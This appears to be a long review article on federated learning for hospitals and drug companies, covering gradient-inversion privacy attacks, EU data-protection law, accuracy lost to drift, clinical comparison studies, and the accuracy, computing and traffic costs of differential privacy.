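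The researchers also define success differently. Du and colleagues call an image with an LPIPS above 0.1 unrecognisable, while Fan and colleagues present an average of 0.34 as evidence of serious leakage, and Zhu and colleagues do the same with 0.45 for faces. The images differ in size and the scores may not be strictly comparable, but many of the other teams' successes would be failures by Du and colleagues' cut-off. Even a blurred face may be recognisable to somebody who knows the person. However, a good overall likeness can miss the detail that matters. Du and colleagues, for example, recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

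A more basic disagreement is about whether a gradient identifies only one set of images. Each parameter gives the attacker one equation, and each number describing a pixel is an unknown. Fan and colleagues argue that a ResNet-10 with 4.9 million parameters provides far more equations than a few small images have unknowns, so there is probably only one solution. But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 unknowns, so a batch of 32 has 4.8 million and a batch of 64 has 9.6 million. The argument therefore doesn't hold for their largest batches. Du and colleagues prove that when there are more unknowns than parameters, at least one other set of images gives the same gradient. FedLeak can still produce a rough likeness then because it favours smooth, natural-looking pictures.

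Having enough equations does not guarantee recovery. Valadi and colleagues started some attacks from the true image with noise added, a much better start than any real attacker would have. For three modern networks adapted to small images, the recovered images were no better than the starting point. The researchers take this as evidence that the gradients lack usable information, though a better search method might still recover more.

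### What a passive server leaves out

All four teams assume that the server follows the rules. A malicious server can change the model it sends out so that the returned gradient contains nearly intact training records. Guo and colleagues found that such attacks can work well with large batches and several local steps, but consider them impractical because data holders can spot the changes. Du and colleagues rank malicious behaviour as the least realistic of six levels of attacker assumptions for the same reason. But a hospital that loads each model without checking it will not notice them, so hospitals need software that checks the model's structure and parameters in every round.

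The attacker might also have a learned prior, a model trained on similar images that helps fill in what the gradient leaves out. Valadi and colleagues exclude this case and say their conclusions do not extend to it. They cite GradViT, which used information from a publicly trained network to reconstruct 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. Vision transformers were the type of network that resisted best in Valadi and colleagues' own tests. Meng, Huang and colleagues, in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, use image generators to attack gradients that already have noise added.

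A server that coordinates hospitals could train a generator on public scans to help reconstruct patients' scans. Du and colleagues found that generators did badly on images unlike their training images, which would help protect patients with unusual conditions. This weakness would also make reconstructions misleading, because the generator may fill in typical features where the patient's scan differs.

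### The Swedish heart-failure project

This dispute has affected at least one project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two health care providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information. It considered gradient inversion difficult but thought it could expose patients' information to another participant. The project did not continue, which Valadi and colleagues attribute to the review.

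They also write that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, increasingly treating it as a way to share data responsibly as long as projects assess the specific risks. They cite a 2026 government inquiry into privacy technology in public administration. The inquiry is good evidence that policy thinking has changed, but it does not mean that IMY has withdrawn its 2023 assessment.

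The Swedish project used tables of patient data, while the four attack studies used images. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the findings carry over to tables. Simple models of tabular data can leak easily. In the three-hospital example, dividing one of hospital C's gradients (−27) by the other (−9) gives its patient's exact severity score, 3.

Combining records makes recovery harder. If A and B merged, their average gradients would be −3 and −2, and the same calculation would give a patient with severity 1.5 who stayed two days. No such patient exists, but the attacker could not tell that from the numbers. With a photograph, an attacker can usually see whether the reconstruction makes sense. Diana, Xu and colleagues argue in *No More Guessing* (2026) that this difference has made tabular data look safer than it is, and they propose an attack that lets the attacker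 verify reconstructions. Image results alone therefore can't show that IMY was too cautious.

### When a model or an update counts as personal data

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters legally whether someone can recover a patient's data from an update or a finished model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The board said that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, rather than assume that it is. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

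The opinion is about models, but its reasoning also supports the legal reviewers cited by Jacquemin, who doubt that updates are anonymous. An update reflects one hospital's data, and the server also knows the model the hospital started from.

Failed image reconstruction would not settle the question, because the board also lists membership inference among the attacks that developers should test for. Membership inference worked well against individual updates in Bai and colleagues' tests, so a hospital could pass Valadi and colleagues' tests and still reveal who was in its training data.

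A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may help some networks. The court held that data stripped of identifying details can be personal data for the organisation that removed them but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying people. A server that receives only the sum of many hospitals' updates therefore has a stronger argument that it is not handling personal data than one that receives each hospital's update. The hospitals would still be handling personal data when they train on their own records.

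### Testing a particular network

Published results vary so much with the setup that a network needs to test its own. A useful test would go roughly as follows.

1. Use the real model and training code, including the activation functions, the normalisation mode, the number of local steps and any compression.
2. Attack updates from the first round and from several later rounds, and include the smallest batch that any data holder might use.
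3. Give the attacker everything the server will really see, along with a generator trained on public data. Run several attacks, because the strongest one in one setup may be weak in another.
4. Repeat the attacks without the update, using only the label and the generator. Whatever the attacker recovers in this way did not come from the hospital's gradient.
5. Look at the worst cases as well as the average, and judge them by whether they identify a patient or reveal something sensitive.

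The test could use public or synthetic records instead of real patient records, as long as they are similar. For tables, the testers can count how many values the attacker got right. For scans, clinicians would need to judge whether the details match, since a score such as PSNR may miss a small lesion.

Valadi and colleagues' comparison with random steps could serve as a quick first check. It takes about 4,000 passes through the model, while a full attack takes around 10,000 iterations and a search for good attack settings about 100,000. In their experiments, every attack failed when the check found no clear direction to follow. Finding a clear direction is weaker evidence that an attack will succeed, because at 224 × 224 pixels the check found one even for models that resisted every attack.

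Even a thorough test covers only known attacks, so hospitals that need a firmer limit on leakage would have to add differential privacy. Hospitals should also repeat the test when the network changes. If hospital C left the three-hospital network, secure aggregation would combine A's update with only one other, and Fan and colleagues' attack could still recover something from a sum of two updates.

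## How much accuracy is lost when data stays local

Hospitals that keep their records local can end up with a worse model than if they pooled them. Suppose the three hospitals use a simpler model that predicts a stay of wx days, with b fixed at 0, and each trains on its one patient until the prediction is exact. A's patient had severity 1 and stayed two days, so A returns w = 2. B returns w = 1 and C returns w = 3, and the server sends out the average, w = 2. In the next round, each hospital fits its own patient again and returns the same value, so w stays at 2 however many rounds they run.

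Pooled training on the three records reaches w = 2.36. Its average loss is 1.87, while the federated model's is 2.17.

The answers differ because the server gives each hospital equal weight, although an error in w matters more for some patients than for others. Raising w by 1 adds one day to the prediction for A's patient and three days to the prediction for C's. The loss depends on the square of the error, so pooled training in effect weights the hospitals' own answers by x², which is 1 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C:

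(1 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 9 × 3) / 14 = 2.36

The federated server receives C's answer of 3 but no sign that it should count nine times as much as A's.

Researchers call this problem drift. During local training, each holder's model moves towards the best answer for its own data and away from the best answer for everyone's. The more steps a holder takes before reporting back, the further its model drifts. With a step size of 0.1, the three hospitals would settle at these values:

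| Local steps per round | Final w | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.11 |
| Until each hospital fits its own patient | 2.00 | 2.17 |

If the hospitals take one gradient step per round, as in FedSGD, they get the same result as they would by pooling their data, so keeping the records local does not by itself lower accuracy. They lose accuracy when they take several local steps per round to send fewer messages, and they lose more when their data differ more.

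Some calculations avoid the problem altogether. Each hospital could send the server xy and x² in a single message. The server would add up each quantity across hospitals to get 33 and 14, then divide to get the pooled answer, 2.36. *Federated Training Performs as Well as Centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (Shaji, Kurian and colleagues, 2026) used this method for one step, in which each site sent a count, a sum and a sum of squares, and the server calculated the exact spread of all the sites' data. Neural networks have no such short summary, so they need many rounds of training. If a hospital has only one patient, the sums reveal that patient's record, as a gradient would.

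### Methods that reduce drift

*Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula et al., 2026) compared six federated methods on medical data, including three that modify FedAvg to handle differences between data holders.

FedProx adds a penalty to each holder's loss that grows with the distance between the holder's model and the one the server sent. In the three-hospital example, a penalty of 5(w − w_server)² makes the rounds settle at 2.22 instead of 2.00, and a penalty ten times as strong brings them to 2.34. But the stronger penalty slows convergence. Each round closes only 4% of the remaining distance to the final value, compared with 28% under the weaker penalty.

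SCAFFOLD corrects each local step by subtracting the hospital's own gradient and adding the average gradient. At w = 2, the gradients are 0 for A, 4 for B and −9 for C, and their average is −1.67. With the correction, all three hospitals start by moving w towards the pooled answer. At w = 2.36 the average gradient is zero, so they stop changing w. The hospitals and the server have to exchange these corrections as well as the model.

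FedNova is for cases where holders take different numbers of local steps, such as when one has more records. It rescales their updates so that a holder does not gain influence just by taking more steps. It would not help in the example, where all three hospitals take the same number of steps.

None of these methods was best in every setting. In the 16 settings where Chhetri and colleagues gave the holders uneven data, FedProx came first in seven and FedAvg in three. On the task of picking out a patient's chest X-ray using their heart trace and blood tests, SCAFFOLD scored 12% to 27%, while plain FedAvg scored 31% to 38%.

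Some of the loss comes from details of the model. *Fed-IGTD* (Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard FedAvg leaves out the averages and spreads stored in batch normalisation layers when it averages the holders' models, because they are not learned parameters. The shared model can therefore end up with statistics that do not suit it.

### What 160 clinical articles found

*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review in *npj Digital Medicine*, is the largest comparison so far. It covers 160 articles from January 2012 to March 2024 that compared decentralised models with pooled or local ones, with 710 decentralised models and 8,149 comparisons in total. A method counted as decentralised if no raw data left its holder. Most of the models (557) used federated learning, and 111 used swarm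 learning or similar designs.

The review covers several ways of scoring a model. Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it clears. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity. The Dice score measures how well the model's outline of, for example, a tumour overlaps with an expert's.

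| Score | Pooled beat decentralised | Decentralised beat local |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 83% |
| Dice score | 78% | 72% |
| Precision | 63–69% | 86% |
| F1 score | 63–69% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 63–69% | 71% |
| Specificity | 54% | 76% |
| AUROC | 51% | 82% |

The right-hand column shows that, on every score, a model trained across several holders usually beat a model that one holder trained alone. Diniz and colleagues think that local models learn quirks of one hospital's equipment and raise false alarms on data from elsewhere, which would explain why precision improved most often.

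These percentages show how often one model beat another, but not by how much. Diniz and colleagues also looked at whether each model scored at least 0.80, which they took as a rough standard for clinical use. When both models reached 0.80 and the pooled one was ahead, its median lead was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the metric. But in up to 18% of comparisons, the pooled model reached 0.80 and the decentralised one did not. The median gap in sensitivity in these cases was 16 points, which could mean many missed diagnoses. In 12% to 15% of comparisons between decentralised and local models, only the decentralised model reached 0.80, with a median gain of between 7.6 points (AUROC) and 27 points (sensitivity).

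### Why accuracy and AUROC give different answers

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off above which doctors act. For example, a pooled model might give two sick patients risks of 0.8 and 0.6 and two healthy ones 0.3 and 0.2, while a federated model gives the same sick patients 0.45 and 0.40 and the healthy ones 0.2 and 0.1. Both models rank the sick above the healthy, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the pooled model gets all four right, while the federated model misses both sick patients and has an accuracy of 50%.

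Lowering the federated model's cut-off to 0.3 fixes this without retraining. Scores can shift this way when hospitals have different rates of disease, because the shared model learns a typical level of risk that may suit none of them. Diniz and colleagues also suspect that poor calibration, a mismatch between predicted and actual risks, explains much of the gap in accuracy. They suggest research on a two-step approach in which hospitals train the model together and then calibrate it locally. If that works, the 78% accuracy figure overstates what hospitals would lose in practice.

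The AUROC figure may understate the loss. A model can rank most patients well and still miss an unusual form of a disease that only one hospital sees, and Diniz and colleagues think that averaging dilutes these rare signals. Accuracy can also understate the loss, since Chushig-Muzo and colleagues found it less sensitive to uneven data than macro-F1, which weights rare and common categories equally. The Dice score is harder to improve afterwards than accuracy, because a new cut-off can make an outline larger or smaller but cannot add a part of the tumour that the model missed.

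The review has limits beyond its choice of scores. Diniz and colleagues did not check for publication bias, and a team with a new federated method has more reason to publish when the method performs nearly as well as pooled training. They included only journal articles, although machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The comparisons are also spread very unevenly across articles. A 2021 study of swarm learning supplied 1,309 comparisons, about 16% of the total, from just four models. When Diniz and colleagues repeated the analysis without the articles that supplied the most comparisons, the percentages generally changed by less than ten points.

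### Studies that disagree about the gap

A meta-analysis of models that predict whether patients will die agrees with the review's AUROC result. In *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, Tahir, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined nine studies and found an average AUROC of 0.81 for federated models (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85) and 0.82 for pooled ones (0.77 to 0.86). The intervals are wide mainly because the studies covered such different patients, so they are of little use for comparing the two approaches on the same patients. Tahir and colleagues rated four of the nine studies at high risk of bias, and none of the nine had checked calibration.

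Results vary more between single studies. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) used blood counts from 25 English donation centres to predict iron deficiency. Their method, FedMAP, learns from all the centres but gives each one its own version of the model. Its average AUROC was 0.872, the same as pooled training, compared with 0.845 for models trained at each centre alone. FedMAP beat the local model at every centre except the one with the best local model, and centres with weaker local models gained most.

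Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, which used five intensive-care databases from the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands to predict whether doctors could lower a patient's ventilator pressure without having to raise it again. Their summary gives an AUROC of 0.81 for pooled training and 0.74 for federated learning. These numbers measure different things, because the 0.81 comes from ranking the test patients of all five databases together, while the 0.74 is the average of the five databases' separate scores.

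The pooled model averaged 0.77 when scored on each database separately, so the real gap was about 0.03, less than half of what the summary suggests, and ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. Two things probably raised the combined score. First, the Swiss and Dutch databases supplied 83% of the cases, and the pooled model scored 0.80 on both. Weighting the five scores by the number of cases gives about 0.79. Second, the success rate varied from 18% in the Swiss data to 46% in one of the American databases. A model that can infer which database a patient comes from can use that to rank patients from different hospitals, but this does not help a doctor choosing between patients on one ward.

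The local models beat the federated model in all five databases and did at least as well as the pooled one. This may be partly because of how Sheikhalishahi and colleagues federated XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Each hospital grew trees on its own data and the server put them all into one collection, so trees grown on Swiss patients helped make predictions for Dutch ones. If hospitals instead sent the server sums of gradients for each possible branch, it could grow nearly the same trees as pooled training.

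Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, had permission to pool data from three US health systems for the experiment. They turned 122,251 intensive-care stays into sequences of events, such as test results and drug doses, and trained a 77-million-parameter model to predict the next event. They then used the model to predict 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. FedAvg scored 0.011 to 0.024 AUROC below pooled training. Pooled training beat the models each hospital trained on its own data by an average of only 0.013, so FedAvg did no better than training alone.

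Burkhart and colleagues also varied how often the hospitals exchanged models, keeping the total amount of training fixed. The average AUROC rose from 0.767 with one exchange to 0.779 with five, and was 0.781 with either 10 or 50. The choice of averaging method mattered far more. FedAdam, which adjusts the size of the server's steps during training, scored 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training.

| Study | Data per holder | Federated AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Local AUROC |
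|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 25 donation centres | About 2,200 samples on average | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.845 |
| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, 5 databases | 9,000 to 127,000 cases | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Burkhart and colleagues, 3 health systems | 22,000 to 66,000 stays | 0.781 | 0.800 | 0.787 |

The amount of local data could explain much of the disagreement. When Burkhart and colleagues gave a hospital only a small part of its data, a federated model trained at the other two hospitals outperformed the local one. The local model caught up after roughly 3,000 examples. Most donation centres had fewer samples than that, while every intensive-care database had more. The tasks differ too much to treat 3,000 as a general threshold, but a small hospital would probably gain more from a federation than a large one.

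Chhetri and colleagues found small gaps between pooled and federated training on most of their five datasets, and a large one on chest X-rays. They describe the typical difference as less than 1% to 1.5%. Their chest X-ray model had to detect 14 findings from an image and its written report. Pooled training reached an AUROC of 0.924, nearly 0.08 higher than the best federated result of 0.848, which was the highest score from six methods and six ways of splitting the data. FedAvg did worse, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12. Differences between the holders do not explain the gap, because it was just as large when each holder had a similar mix of findings. The holders may have trained for too few rounds, or each may have fitted its own share of the images too closely.

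### Why a federated model sometimes wins

In some studies, federated training beats pooled training. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, Chhetri and colleagues' best federated model had an F1 score of 87.9, compared with 87.1 for pooled training. They suggest that averaging updates from different data adds randomness that steers training towards models that work better on new cases. Luck is a simpler explanation, because 87.9 is the best of 18 federated results and there was only one pooled result. Plain FedAvg scored between 86.9 and 87.2, about the same as pooled training.

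Three of the studies in Tahir and colleagues' meta-analysis found that federated logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors, outperformed the pooled version. No federated version of this model can fit the training records better than a fully trained pooled one. It can do better only on new patients, either by chance or because stopping short of the best possible fit avoids learning quirks of the training data. Pooled training could also avoid learning those quirks by stopping earlier or adding a penalty.

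Methods such as FedMAP could more plausibly outperform a pooled model, because they do not require every centre to use the same model. If donation centres serve different populations or handle samples differently, a single pooled model has to compromise between them. A fair comparison would also let each centre adjust the pooled model to its own data.

Shaji and colleagues' November 2026 study of image generation shows that a federated model can do better on one measure and worse on another. They trained models to generate brain scans of healthy people and of people with Alzheimer's disease, using 7,321 labelled scans divided among five sites by study phase or scanner maker. The federated model's scans were more realistic by a standard measure (1.14 compared with 1.84, where lower is better). A classifier trained on real scans also recognised the intended diagnosis slightly more reliably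 in the federated scans (AUROC 0.934 compared with 0.922).

But the federated scans were too similar to one another. The average similarity between two healthy brains was 0.918 in the federated set, 0.905 in the pooled set and 0.896 among real scans. Shaji and colleagues think that averaging pulled the model towards anatomy that all the sites share, so it produced fewer unusual brains. Being close to the average can also help scans score well for realism. A hospital that wanted artificial scans to make up for a shortage of rare cases would probably prefer the pooled model.

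The training schedules also differed. The pooled model trained on 160 scans at a time and each federated site on 20, so one pass through the data took about 46 steps for the pooled model and between 53 and 87 for each site. The extra steps at the federated sites may explain some of the difference in realism.

### Simulated federations and real ones

Most of these results come from simulations, in which researchers hold all the data and divide it among simulated participants. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 772 health care papers and found that only 25 (3.2%) described real deployments. Accuracy in those 25 was generally close to that of pooled training.

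Simulations vary in how realistic they are. One study in the mortality meta-analysis divided a single Singapore hospital's patients into ten artificial sites, which would have shared equipment and record-keeping. Chhetri and colleagues used a formula to give some data holders far more cases of certain diagnoses than others. This can create larger differences in patient mix than exist between real hospitals, but it does not reproduce differences in scanners or working habits. Only their brain tumour data came already divided by medical centre. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues used real databases with real inconsistencies. The Swiss hospital recorded vital signs every two to five minutes, and the share of missing values for albumin, a blood protein, ranged from 42% to 99% across the databases. But they ran the federation on one computer, where no hospital could go offline or fall behind.

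Zhang and colleagues set up their software at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. That deployment tested whether the system enforced rules about who could take part in a study and for how long. Training across the institutions had not yet been approved, so the AUROC of 0.872 comes from the simulation.

Evidence from real deployments has a different bias. Researchers can compare federated training with pooled training only where someone is allowed to pool the data, so the evidence comes mostly from places where federated learning was least necessary. Where the data cannot be pooled, participants can usually tell only whether the shared model beats their local ones.

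### Drug companies that will not pool their data

Drug companies treat their measurements of how chemicals behave as trade secrets. In the MELLODDY project, ten of them trained a shared model on more than 2.6 billion measurements covering over 21 million compounds. All ten ended up with better models, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, but the gains were modest. The range of compounds for which the models could make confident predictions grew by a median of 12% across the companies.

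In the project, the shared model closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score for one kind of prediction, and 2% for another. If a company's own model scored 0.70 out of 1, closing 4% of the gap would raise the score to 0.712. The ten companies already had large data collections, so a small gain fits the pattern in the hospital studies. Nobody knows how much better a model trained on pooled data would have been.

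Secrecy also makes the test harder to design. If company A tests the shared model on a compound that closely resembles one in company B's training data, the model may look better at predicting new chemistry than it is. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* (2021) explains that the partners could not prevent this by comparing all their compounds, because even the similarity between two companies' compounds is confidential.

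In a newer project, five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together, on several thousand secret structures each. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported in October 2025 that the companies wanted a more powerful tool without giving up their secrets. *Federated Learning*, a page from Apheris, which supplied the technology, says that the training took less than ten weeks and calls the result state of the art, though Apheris has a commercial interest in that claim. Apheris has since brought together four founding partners in a larger network, described in its *Federated Network*, which adds measurements of how strongly drugs bind and results from large screening experiments.

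Federated learning may be harder for antibodies and other biological drugs. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) describes a pilot called FAITE, in which five companies are testing it on such drugs. Marti Head of Amgen, one of the five, says that differences in companies' experiments and formats limit how well a model works across organisations. Drift would be a particular risk here, because two companies could record different values for the same antibody.

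### Language models built from separate parts

Another way to avoid drift is to skip averaging. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a family of language models built as a mixture of experts, a design in which a model contains several large blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router chooses which experts handle each piece of text. One expert is trained on public data. Each data holder then trains its own expert on its private data whenever it chooses and shares only the finished parameters. The developers combine the experts without further joint training.

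Adding the private experts to the public one improved results by a relative 41% on average. The combined model also beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by 10.1%. With the same amount of computing, it outperformed an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data without restrictions. A pooled model with more computing might overtake it, so separate training may not be better in general. The results do show that a model can learn from several private collections without the repeated exchanges that federated learning needs.

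The design also lets a user switch off an expert, and so remove the influence of its training data, without retraining the model. Averaging parameters does not allow this. However, each holder must share a block of parameters trained only on its own data, which seems an easier target for the extraction attacks described earlier than an average over many holders.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the idea to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions and do particular tasks. *KALAVAI* (2026) gives a way to predict when combining independently trained specialists will work, which data holders would want to know before paying to train them.

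### A comparison that would settle the size of the loss

Burkhart and colleagues' experiment is the best template for a decisive test, because it used separate health systems, a real pooled baseline, and the same network and amount of training for the federated and pooled models. A stronger version would include more hospitals, some of them small. The researchers would put equal effort into tuning the federated, pooled and local models, and let each hospital adjust the two shared models to its own patients, as it would in practice. They would score all three on later patients at each hospital and average the results in the same way. They would also test at hospitals that took no part in the training, where local models usually do worst.

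Evaluations should report AUROC and the sensitivity at a cut-off each hospital chooses for itself, to separate a real loss of accuracy from a shift in the model's scores. The test set also has to be large. Burkhart and colleagues had at least 4,400 test patients at each health system, and the margin of error on each AUROC was still 0.010 to 0.014, about the size of the smallest gap they were trying to measure. Comparing the models patient by patient, over several training runs, would reduce this uncertainty.

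A test of how much drift reduces accuracy should first leave out privacy noise, which can reduce it far more. In Chushig-Muzo and colleagues' experiments with five holders, noise strong enough to hide each holder's contribution substantially worsened the model. The gain in Google's comparison of its two keyboard systems came largely from a better schedule for adding noise, so that comparison does not measure drift either.

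A hospital network that cannot pool its data could still estimate the accuracy loss by training the same model twice, once with FedAvg and once with FedSGD, with every hospital taking part in every round. FedSGD then stands in for pooled training, apart from complications such as batch normalisation, so the difference in accuracy between the two models is the loss due to drift. FedSGD needs many more rounds, which is practical for a small model and a few hospitals. The hospitals should use secure aggregation, since single-step updates are the easiest to invert. A small difference would mean that removing drift by pooling the data would gain them little accuracy.

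## What stronger protection costs in noise, computing and communication

Even when a network keeps drift small, the random noise that differential privacy requires can reduce its accuracy. The size of the loss depends heavily on who adds the noise.

Suppose 10,000 phones each hold a number between −1 and 1, an analyst wants the average, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 is enough to hide any one phone's number. With central noise, a trusted server sums the numbers and adds noise once. The total is typically off by 5, so the average is off by 5/10,000 = 0.0005. With local noise, each phone adds noise of 5 to its own number before sending it, so nobody has to trust the server. Random errors partly cancel, so the total is typically off by 5 × √10,000 = 500 and the average by 0.05, which is 100 times the central error. If the true average is 0.02, the local result could easily have the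 wrong sign. Matching the central error with local noise would take 100 million phones.

A better local method would not close the gap. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) proves that any local method for adding up yes-or-no answers has an error that grows roughly with the square root of the number of participants, unless they exchange many rounds of messages. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) describes a Google system that relied on local noise and missed a signal common to a million users, even with billions of reports.

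The gap in error between local and central noise depends on how many parties add noise, not on how many records they hold. If 30 hospitals each add enough noise to hide any one of their patients, the error is √30, or about 5.5, times the error with central noise. Local noise therefore reduces accuracy far less in a hospital network than among phones, where many more parties add noise.

### Many small noises that add up to one

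Secure aggregation allows a third arrangement, called distributed noise. Each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, far too little to hide its number, but the server sees only the total. Across 10,000 phones, the noise in that total has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √10,000 = 5, the same as when the server adds the noise itself.

| Arrangement | Noise each phone adds | Noise in the total | Error in the average | What people must trust |
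|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | 5 | 0.0005 | The server |
| Local | 5 | 500 | 0.05 | Their own phone |
| Distributed | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0005 | The cryptography and enough of the other phones |

*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) gives a practical way to do this. Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, so each phone rounds its update and adds whole-number noise. In the paper's experiments, 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match the accuracy achieved with centrally added noise.

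The match no longer holds if phones drop out, because the total then lacks their noise. If 2,000 of the 10,000 phones drop out, the noise in the total falls from 5 to about 4.5, and the privacy loss, measured in zCDP, rises by a quarter. Phones can add slightly more noise to allow for this, which somewhat reduces accuracy when every phone reports.

Participants who collude can also subtract their own noise. If hospitals A, B and C share noise of 5 equally, each adds about 2.9. If A and B collude, only C's 2.9 still protects C, and its privacy loss is three times the budget. With local noise, C would keep its full protection whatever the others did. *Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation* (Vithana, 2024) proposes a compromise in which participants' noises partly cancel one another. It is more accurate than local noise and handles dropouts and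 collusion better than distributed noise.

Distributed noise also works best for sums. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, note that it does not match central noise on some harder problems, and that a phone can contribute only what it can compute itself. Noise linked across rounds, as in Google's keyboard training, needs a protocol that carries information from one round to the next. *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024) proposes one.

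### Accuracy at a stated budget

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that federated studies often leave out key privacy settings, which makes their accuracy figures hard to interpret. The studies below give enough detail to interpret theirs.

*GraMFedDHAR* (2025) trained models to recognise people's activities from sensor data. Federated models without differential privacy passed 95% accuracy within a few rounds. With ε = 2.5 they reached 90%, and with ε = 0.1 they struggled to exceed 50%. Pooled training with the same kind of noise improved more slowly and less steadily, so pooling the data did not remove the noise's effect on training.

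Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tried to hide each data holder's entire contribution in a network of five. On a small radar dataset, macro-F1 fell from about 0.95 to 0.27 as they increased the noise. Their largest noise multiplier was 12, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 1.5 over 15 rounds. At that setting, after the server averages the five updates, the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter is 2.4 times the size of the largest update a holder may send. With 10,000 holders, the ratio would be 0.0012.

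Noise reduces accuracy much less when a network adds it only once. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues also added noise to a summary of how the data columns relate to one another, which each data holder sends before training. Accuracy stayed about the same even at ε = 0.5.

Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, used Swedish health records to predict heart attacks and heart failure. They divided 660,427 people among four sites by county and ran the training over the public internet. A small neural network had an AUROC of 0.672 with pooled data, 0.680 with FedAvg and 0.657 with local noise. Despite the small drop in AUROC, the noisy model flagged only 8% of the people who later fell ill, compared with 18% for plain FedAvg.

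The privacy guarantee was also weaker than ε = 1 suggests, because that value sets the noise for each round, and simple addition over 250 rounds gives a total ε of up to 250. For a logistic regression model, the researchers settled on ε = 10,000, which guarantees practically no privacy, and the AUROC still fell from 0.663 to 0.623.

Some of this loss can be avoided. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) reports that varying the amount of local noise over time and between parameters gave accuracy 5 to 7 percentage points higher than fixed noise under equivalent privacy limits.

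Pooled training at large scale also loses accuracy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch at ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It scored 39.1 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 61.0 for Google's ordinary model of the same size. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, it scored 11.2 against 39.8. Part of the gap may be due to VaultGemma's older design rather than to privacy protection. The researchers judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. In return, tests detected no memorised training text.

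To dilute the noise, the VaultGemma team averaged about 518,000 sequences in every step and ran 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the dataset. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, explain how to divide a computing budget when training with differential privacy. The best model is typically at least ten times smaller than it would be without differential privacy, because a larger model has more parameters that need noise, while the limit on each person's total contribution stays the same. Beyond some point, more computing barely helps unless the builder also finds more data or accepts a larger ε. Hospitals with small datasets are likely to reach that point early.

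Clipping also adds computation. Ordinary training computes one gradient for a whole batch, but DP-SGD has to limit the size of each record's gradient separately. Capano and colleagues found that a naive way of doing this can slow training by a factor of 200. Software that processes several records in parallel avoids much of the slowdown.

### How much traffic the model creates

In every round, the server sends each site the current model and gets back an update of the same size. A model with one billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 GB, so each site transfers 4 GB per round and 800 GB over 200 rounds. With 20 sites, the server transfers 16 TB in total.

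Moving the model can take far more traffic than moving the data. The 378,035 clinical notes in Ronaghi and colleagues' memorisation study would fill about 2 GB if a note averages 5 KB, so moving the model would take 400 times as much traffic as moving the notes once. For an archive of scans that runs to many terabytes, moving the model would take less traffic than moving the data.

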